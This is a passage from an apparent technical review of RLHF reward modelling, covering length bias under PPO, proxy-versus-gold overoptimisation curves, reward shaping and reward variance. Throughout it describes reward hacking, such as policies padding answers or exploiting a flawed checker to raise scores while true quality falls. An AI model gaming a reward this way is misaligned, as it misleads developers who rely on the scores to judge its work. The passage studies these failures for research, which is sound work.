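Here $\theta$ is the model's overall quality relative to the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. The correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation with human rankings of models from 0.94 to 0.98.

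Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias might explain their result. That explanation fits Stack well, where choosing longer answers raised the win rate, but it fits WebGPT less well. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers did not beat the shorter SFT answers, and one PPO variant with normalised rewards won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO despite averaging 128 tokens instead of 230. If the judges did favour length, lower quality in the longer answers must have offset that preference.

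A length-controlled win rate would help but might not be conclusive. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction can be unreliable when a model doesn't write both short and long answers, because the regression then has little basis for separating length from quality. Standard PPO on WebGPT could easily have this problem. The corrected win rate can also still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

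Tests of newer judges disagree about how much length bias remains. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with longer versions that added no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer versions, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where 0 means no preference. They also chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88 to 100% of cases, so they recognised some differences in quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure and found a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on the MT-Bench benchmark, but cautions that this may not hold for other tasks.

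### Whether the reward model or PPO lengthens answers

Singhal and colleagues tried four separate changes to PPO to stop answers from getting longer: raising the KL coefficient, adding a reward term that discouraged long answers, leaving overlong answers out of the updates, and normalising the rewards. Some of these runs failed to learn. In all the others, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO.

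On WebGPT, however, three of the changes kept the average length at 120 to 128 tokens, which removed roughly 80% of the increase. The resulting answers won 45 to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. Two of the three changes, the higher KL coefficient and the normalisation, also change the reward that PPO maximises.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models' scores depended on length much more. Within sets of eight generated answers, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual preference pairs during reward-model training and found that the models' confidence stayed low on most of them. Among the pairs that the models ranked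 confidently, the preferred answer was usually longer when the ranking was correct and usually shorter when it was wrong.

They then trained new reward models in three ways. One used data balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Another dropped pairs according to the original model's confidence. A third added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question, to encourage relevance. The table shows each reward model's correlation with length and the win rate of the resulting PPO model against standard PPO.

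| Reward-model training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced lengths | −0.13, no PPO run | −0.09, 57% | 0.62, 44% |
| Filtered by confidence | 0.67, 44% | 0.31, 44% | 0.57, 50% |
| Added mismatched answers | 0.35, 49% | 0.37, 58% | 0.43, 44% |

Balancing reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers than the SFT model and better answers than standard PPO, so PPO could improve the SFT model without lengthening its answers.

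Singhal and colleagues therefore attribute the problem mainly to the reward model and its data. Rewards already depended on length before PPO began, and restraining PPO mostly reduced the reward gain without shifting it to other features. Two smaller experiments support this conclusion. PPO did not lengthen answers when the reward model scored harmlessness, where longer answers tended to score lower. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model, lengthened answers on all three datasets.

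But PPO may have its own length bias. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that when the reward comes only at the end and $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO's loss favours longer responses if the reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive. The SFT model's average reward was −0.45 on WebGPT, 0.05 on Stack and 4.4 on RLCD. Answers lengthened on all three, including the two with positive average rewards, so this bias can't be the common cause. It could have added to the lengthening on WebGPT, where answers lengthened most and normalising the rewards sharply reduced the increase.

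*ODIN* (2024) tested changes to both the optimiser and the reward model, comparing judge scores at similar lengths. A tighter clipping range improved scores by about 2.5 points, while reusing older samples more heavily made long answers more likely. Changing the reward model worked better than tuning the optimiser. *ODIN* trained one output of the reward model to track length and another to avoid tracking it, then used only the second during reinforcement learning. This improved results under both PPO and ReMax, a relative of REINFORCE, so the benefit did not depend on PPO. The reward model seems to determine whether longer answers earn more reward, while the optimiser's settings affect how far the policy moves towards them.

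### Longer runs and newer reward models

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, came closest to repeating the length-only experiment. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. Scores from a separate gold reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, even though the length reward kept rising. This is compatible with the result from Singhal and colleagues, who never trained for more than 400 steps and used a target length that discouraged answers of extreme length.

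Kim and Seo got a steady rise in the gold reward by also rewarding relevance and penalising repetition. Their final rule often beat a strong open reward model, UltraRM-13B. But for questions with a definite answer, the rule compared the response with a reference answer, so it used information that a simple length rule lacks.

More recent evidence suggests that a good learned reward can improve answers in ways other than making them longer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings, using either an answer checker or a learned reward model. On the same maths prompts, switching to the reward model raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 29.9% to 34.3%, although the answers became slightly shorter. On questions from many subjects, the same switch raised the score from 35.1% to 47.8%. Training on chat prompts with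 the reward model gave a score of 61.2%, or 68.8% without the length correction. A second judge gave lower scores but still preferred this model to those trained with answer checkers. Yin and colleagues did not train a model on length alone, so their results can't show how much of these gains a length reward would have matched.

Newer systems still exploit length when the reward allows it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescaled the reward to discourage unnecessary length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

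Suppressing length can have side effects, however. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a learned reward and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using four seeds for each penalty strength. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. Removing the length bias from the reward model may be safer, since *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports no loss of reasoning or knowledge after PPO with such reward models. With either method, a run that suppresses length may also differ from the original in other ways, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to length alone.

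## Making one reward model the truth to measure errors in another

Kim and Seo could tell when their length reward stopped helping because a second, larger reward model scored the same answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had based an experiment on this idea in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking how a reward model fails during training normally takes a great many human judgements, so they used a large reward model's scores instead.

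Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project, as their gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Most of these language models had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion.

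They optimised with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

### The overoptimisation curves

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

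$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains erode (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Both depend on the optimiser and the proxy. For PPO, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula can't hold near the start of optimisation, because its slope is infinite there.

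The coefficients in this example are invented because the published fits appear only as graphs. The example uses $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for PPO, and a proxy score of $0.35d$ because the real proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
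| 55 | 7.4 | 2.60 | 0.74 |
| 144 | 12.0 | 4.20 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 7.00 | 0.01 |

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^2$, a KL divergence of about 55. By a KL divergence of about 400, it has fallen back to its starting value, even though the proxy score has risen steadily.

The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mostly responsible for $\beta$. Ordinary noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a higher proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score.

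One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

### What best-of-n reveals about PPO

Best-of-n has no gradients, critic, advantages or clipping, and it does not change the model's weights. Its gold score still fell, so errors in the reward model are enough to cause overoptimisation without PPO. Methods related to DPO, which train no separate reward model, provide similar evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score.

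The optimiser still matters. At a given KL divergence, best-of-n had gained more gold score than PPO, and it began to overoptimise at a lower divergence. These differences don't show that PPO is the weaker but safer optimiser, because the two looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher gold peak.

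The two comparisons disagree because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, whether or not the movement affects the reward. Suppose the SFT model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model is indifferent. A policy that always writes "Sure" has a divergence of $\log 2 = 0.69$ and has gained nothing. For best-of-n, the divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

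which is 0.64 for $n = 4$. Picking the best of four answers therefore costs less divergence than a pointless habit. Even $n = 60{,}000$ costs only 10.0. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement probably did nothing for either score.

Comparing PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy scores is fairer, because both methods optimise the proxy score. The highest gold score each method reaches is also informative, although stopping at that point requires the gold model. PPO reached a higher maximum gold score than best-of-n, which is an optimiser effect under these particular proxies.

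Later work has varied the training algorithm in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained PPO and several alternatives against one proxy, scored them with one gold model, and repeated this at three proxy sizes. Proxy scores rose under all the algorithms, but the paper's own method, BSPO, reached the highest gold score. The outcome therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the proxy, because algorithms differ in how much they exploit the proxy's errors.

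### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL coefficients, using a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score resembled early stopping, because the gold score followed the same curve as divergence grew, but the policy stopped diverging sooner.

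The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the drift from the starting policy even in the runs without a KL penalty.

Results in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) are compatible with this finding, although they seem to contradict it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models with PPO on a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The median gold score over five seeds was 9.16 without a penalty and 16.81 with a well-chosen KL penalty, compared with 16.37 before training. These scores were measured at the end of training, so a penalty that merely stopped the policy near its peak gold score would produce the same pattern. To show that a penalty does more than stop training early, an experimenter would have to compare the penalised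 run with the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run.

### Training on the gold reward itself

Gao and colleagues did not report training a policy on the gold model. Such a run would help to separate two reasons for a disappointing gold score: PPO may optimise poorly, or it may optimise the wrong target well. Let $G(r, A)$ be the gold score after algorithm $A$ trains on reward $r$, with the same limit on divergence throughout. Then

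$$G(\text{gold}, \text{ideal}) - G(\text{proxy}, \text{PPO}) = \big[G(\text{gold}, \text{ideal}) - G(\text{gold}, \text{PPO})\big] + \big[G(\text{gold}, \text{PPO}) - G(\text{proxy}, \text{PPO})\big]$$

The first bracket is PPO's failure to optimise, and the second is the loss from giving PPO the wrong target. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines the loss from using a proxy as the gap between a model aligned to the gold reward and one aligned to the proxy. It assumes both models are optimally aligned to their respective rewards, so the gap excludes optimiser error.

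We can explain the fall after the peak without training PPO on the gold model. The proxy score was still rising, so PPO was still improving the reward it was trained on. But without a run on the gold model, we don't know how high the peak could have been. In the invented example, if that run had also levelled off at 0.74, a better reward model would not have raised the peak. If it had reached 2, the proxy's errors would be the main obstacle.

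No published study seems to have run this test with PPO, a language model and a learned gold reward all together. Three come close.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model directly on their gold reward model, and separately on five proxies that had learned from the gold model's labels. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised the gold score faster than the gold reward did. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and could also fall.

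Razin and colleagues explain this by reward variance, which measures how much a reward's scores differ across the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward can rank every pair correctly and still give likely responses almost the same score, so the optimiser gets little signal. After normalisation, the variance was 0.256 for the gold reward and between 0.314 and 0.630 for the proxies. They prove that as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. They also compressed the gold scores to a variance of 0.111 without changing any rankings, and this perfectly accurate reward did worse than less accurate proxies.

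If optimisation on the gold reward is slow, a short run can therefore make the proxy look harmless or even helpful. PPO might behave differently, because normalising advantages would offset part of any difference in spread between the two rewards.

Laidlaw and colleagues did use PPO, but not on language tasks. They trained on the true reward in three simulators and a small gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. The regularised column gives the result for the best of several penalties for departing from a sensible base policy.

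| Task | Base policy | Proxy | Proxy, regularised | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

PPO beat the base policy on all four tasks when it had the true reward, and did worse than the base policy on all four with the unregularised proxy. The target was the main problem. The gridworld shows an optimiser effect as well, because PPO did better with a regularised proxy than with the true reward. Some policy better than 8.54 existed, and PPO aimed at the right target without finding it. (The comparison favours the proxy a little, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose its penalty by the true reward.)

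They left out the true-reward run for their language model because the gold model "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". That is a good reason to doubt that the gold score would still measure quality, but a weaker reason to skip the run as a diagnosis of PPO, since a policy that raises the score with nonsense has still optimised it. A second judge could then check whether the higher score reflected better quality.

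Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, computed the true reward exactly instead of using a learned gold model. Their 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and a computer can work out exactly which features of the request determined the decision. They trained the model with REINFORCE, using advantages relative to a group of responses. Training on the true reward raised the true score on held-out programs from 0.731 to 0.838 with one seed and 0.905 with another. When a flawed checker supplied the reward, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The checker could not detect padding, and one explanation from late in training cited eight features where three were enough.

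The optimiser could clearly learn this task, so most of the damage came from the checker. The size of the damage is less certain because it varied across the ten replication runs. All ten showed some damage, but in three it was within two standard errors of zero.

### Reward shaping under PPO, A2C and GRPO

Another approach keeps the flawed reward model and changes how its scores enter training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, first posted in February 2025 and since revised, replace the raw score $r$ with

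$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns score differences into preference probabilities. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR). It grows fastest when the two responses score about the same, then levels off towards 1, so very high scores earn little extra.

The study compared raw and shaped rewards on four base models under PPO, GRPO and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), which has a critic but no clipping. It used GPT-5-nano instead of a gold model to judge whether the trained model's answers beat the SFT model's. The percentages below are the trained model's win rates.

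| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined slowly, shaped kept improving | Raw fell to 40%, shaped stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to 0%, shaped stable | Raw fell to 0%, shaped avoided collapse | Mild late decline in both |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed, shaped stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell from 68% to 52%, shaped ended near 62% |
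| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved slowly | Both stable, with little gain | Raw ended at 84%, shaped at 81% |

This is close to a crossed design, and it shows an interaction. Shaping prevented collapses under the two algorithms with critics but made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards are hard for a critic to learn, which makes the advantages unreliable. Clipping can't be the common cause of the collapses, because A2C doesn't use it.

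Comparisons between columns need care because, for Llama, the policy's learning rate was ten times higher under GRPO than under PPO, and twice as high under PPO as under A2C. Some collapses might also have numerical causes. Comparing raw with shaped rewards within a single cell is cleaner.

Even there, PAR's shaping not only caps differences between scores but also shrinks them at least fourfold, because the slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4. Because Fu and colleagues normalise advantages, the shrinking acts much like a higher KL coefficient. In their separate test with PPO, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate.

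Two other methods in their study suggest that the scale of the scores matters a great deal. Both rescale the scores linearly during training, one dividing by the running standard deviation and the other by the running range, which is always at least twice as large. After one epoch of PPO with Gemma2-2B, dividing by the standard deviation gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.03% against the SFT model on AlpacaEval. Dividing by the range gave 67.0%, not far below PAR's 70.8%. The raw reward gave 0.1%.

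Much of PAR's benefit could therefore come from a heavier effective KL penalty, though smaller rewards may also be easier for the critic. The difference in scale could also explain GRPO's weaker response, because GRPO's normalisation cancels most changes of scale. PAR's levelling-off does seem to help in longer runs, since its win rate held up through a second epoch while range scaling's fell. Tuning the KL coefficient for each version of the reward would separate these effects.

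Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is a longer period in which stopping training gives a good model. Some of the raw-reward runs therefore also passed through good policies before they failed.

### How far to trust the gold model

The gold model is a learned network too. On the sponge riddle, best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge", so the experiment counted the pothole answer as an improvement.

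This design cannot detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers raises both scores and appears to improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy and gold models were all GPT-3 networks and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so shared errors are likely. Real quality therefore probably starts to fall sooner than the curves show. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the gap between labels and what people actually want.

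Their labels were also unrealistically consistent, since the gold model always preferred the same response in a given pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested the effect of noise, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and drawing the labels at random, so that the response with the lower gold score was often preferred when the scores were close. As a result, 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones. The best achievable gold score still grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although the fit was slightly looser. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

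These experiments used best-of-n and a direct approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy, made by reweighting samples from the reference model, without training any policies. The same growth law fitted both methods. The label noise was independent from pair to pair, so more data averages it out. But human labellers can share a preference for confident or flattering answers, and more data would only teach the reward model that preference more accurately.

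Recent studies use larger gold models, but their results still depend on the particular judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with an online form of DPO, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. Proxy judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold judge's labels more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

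## Swapping one learned reward model for another

Outside simulations, nobody has a gold reward, so developers compare reward models by training a policy with each one and testing the policies. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues did this as part of a larger study. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and changed the preference data, training algorithm, reward model and PPO training prompts in turn. They tested every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, from factual knowledge to safety, and averaged the category scores. The original SFT model scored 56.8.

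### Changing one component at a time

The preference data made the most difference. Fourteen datasets, all used with DPO, gave averages between 51.5 and 61.0. DPO does without a separate reward model by turning Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy around. If a policy is ideal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the usual reward-model loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss for the policy itself:

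$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training makes the chosen response $y_c$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_r$. It uses a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy.

For five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and ran PPO. PPO beat DPO on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 in truthfulness. Switching from DPO to PPO also adds a separate reward model and newly generated responses, so the 0.7 points can't be attributed to PPO's update rule alone. The margin is also close to the noise, since the study reports two scores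 for the same PPO set-up, 62.2 and 61.7.

The next experiment kept PPO and changed the reward model. The reward models had 13 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback (about 61,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4) or on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons. The table includes scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the SFT model scored 46.0.

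| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | All benchmarks, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The RewardBench scores span 18.8 points but the PPO averages span only 1.2, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy. On GSM8K, the two 70B models were almost equally good at picking the best of 16 answers, but their PPO policies scored 6.5 points apart. This may be partly because best-of-16 applies the reward model to the test questions themselves, whereas PPO applied it to general UltraFeedback prompts and the policy had to generalise to maths. When PPO trained on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, the best policy reached 62%.

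Changing one component at a time can't reveal an interaction between two components, because that requires a run that changes both. Ivison and colleagues ran such combinations for reward models and prompts, and found an interaction. GSM8K training prompts clearly improved maths scores with either 70B reward model, but with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, any prompts other than UltraFeedback's made maths scores worse. Testing prompts only with the 13B model would have suggested that maths prompts don't improve maths scores.

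The reward model also interacted with the KL coefficient. The lower coefficient worked well with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model but caused large drops in the overall average with the 13B version. Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important component, followed by algorithm, reward model and prompts. They tested most components in a single sequence, so a different sequence might have given a different ranking.

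### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues used to explain their runs on a gold reward, can also stop a more accurate reward model from helping. For a prompt $x$ and the current policy, the variance is

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\right]$$

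The right-hand side is half the average squared difference in score between two responses drawn from the policy, whereas accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

A simplified policy shows why low variance slows learning. Suppose each possible response has its own adjustable score $\theta_y$, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ for one response is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, so the squared length of the whole gradient is

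$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \text{Var}(r)$$

If the variance is close to zero, the objective is almost flat around the current policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink as well, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the policy stays on the flat part for a long time. This result covers ordinary language models, although it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

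In the following invented example, model A ranks all three responses correctly and model B gets one of the three pairs wrong.

| Response | Starting probability | Gold score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.200 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Poor | 0.799 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Both models use the full range from 0 to 1. But A spends nearly all of that range on a response the policy writes once in a thousand attempts, so its variance is 0.001, compared with 0.160 for B. With gold scores $g$, the gold average initially rises at the rate

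$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(g(y)-\bar g)(r(y)-\bar r)$$

which is 0.0005 for A and 0.041 for B. The less accurate model starts out about 84 times faster.

With unlimited training the order would reverse, because A steers the policy towards the excellent response, while B steers it towards the good one, which has a gold score of 0.8. Best-of-n also favours A, since it uses only each reward model's ranking of the responses. With 1,000 samples, A's choices would average 0.93 and B's 0.80. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the optimiser and on how long it runs.

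Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for the simplified policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold score by a given amount. Training with another model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the score quickly, if that model gives a clearly higher score to one good response that the policy already writes fairly often.

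They did not test PPO, whose normalised advantages would change the example. In a batch with no excellent responses, A's scores are exactly B's divided by 100, so without a KL penalty, normalisation would make the two runs identical. With a penalty, by the earlier identity, the same KL coefficient weighs 100 times as heavily on A. Critic errors of a given size would also matter more for A. Under PPO, low reward variance may therefore result in a policy that hardly moves unless someone lowers the KL coefficient.

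### Reward variance in training runs

Razin and colleagues trained their five proxy reward models on different mixes of pairs, ranging from only pairs generated by the policy that RLOO would later train to only pairs generated by other language models. The reward model trained only on the policy's pairs was right on 66.0% of pairs from the policy and 63.0% of pairs from elsewhere. The one trained only on other models' pairs was right on 58.7% and 76.2% respectively, so it would have scored higher on an ordinary benchmark. However, its reward variance was only half as large, and the policy learned poorly from it.

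The sixth reward model in the comparison was the flattened gold reward that did worse than less accurate proxies. It was rather artificial, because Razin and colleagues made it by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half the training prompts. This left RLOO with almost no signal on those prompts, but GRPO's normalisation would largely have undone the scaling.

Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score after one epoch. Accuracy's correlation with that gain was −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on other responses, partly because the flattened model was perfectly accurate by design. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and gold gain fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance predicted the gain in proxy reward better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across all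 five experiments. This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy determines how much of that rise is real improvement.

In a second set of experiments, they trained several starting policies with four public reward models, using both RLOO and GRPO. Each cell gives the rise in gold score, averaged over three runs, first for RLOO and then for GRPO.

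| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 / 0.067 | 0.278 / 0.281 | 0.124 / 0.159 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.280 / 0.290 | 0.105 / 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 / 0.101 | 0.320 / 0.274 | 0.097 / 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 / 0.080 | 0.274 / 0.279 | 0.101 / 0.140 |

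With RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best teacher for Llama-3.2-1B but among the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. High reward variance was not enough to make a reward model a good teacher. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised the score it assigned more than training on any other reward model did. But it was also the least accurate, and little of that rise carried over to the gold score.

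The table is also a crossed design. GRPO did worse than RLOO with all four reward models on Pythia-1B and better with all four on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so experiments on each starting policy alone would have reached opposite conclusions about which algorithm is stronger. Reward variance may be part of the reason. GRPO's rescaling should help most when variance is low, and variance was lowest for the instruction-tuned model (0.26 to 0.34). But variance was highest for Llama-3.2-1B, where the two algorithms mostly tied, so it can't be the whole explanation. Which reward model did better could also depend on the algorithm. On Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B beat GRM-Gemma-2-2B by 0.040 with RLOO and trailed it by 0.016 with GRPO. This interaction is large relative to the spread between runs, but it is also the most striking of many possible comparisons.

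Slow learning can therefore be mistaken for a weak optimiser when the cause is the combination of reward and policy. Trying a second optimiser may seem to confirm the mistake, because an algorithm that rescales small differences in reward will learn faster. Likewise, if PPO falls short of the best possible gold score, part of the shortfall may arise because the gold reward is nearly flat for that policy. A team can check for this before training, with little compute, by sampling responses from the policy and measuring the spread of their scores. Razin and colleagues used ten responses to each of 500 prompts. Multiplying the scores by a constant is not a reliable fix, since it amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates along with the signal, and it did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

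### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Two reward models can lead to different policies even when they share the same architecture and data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

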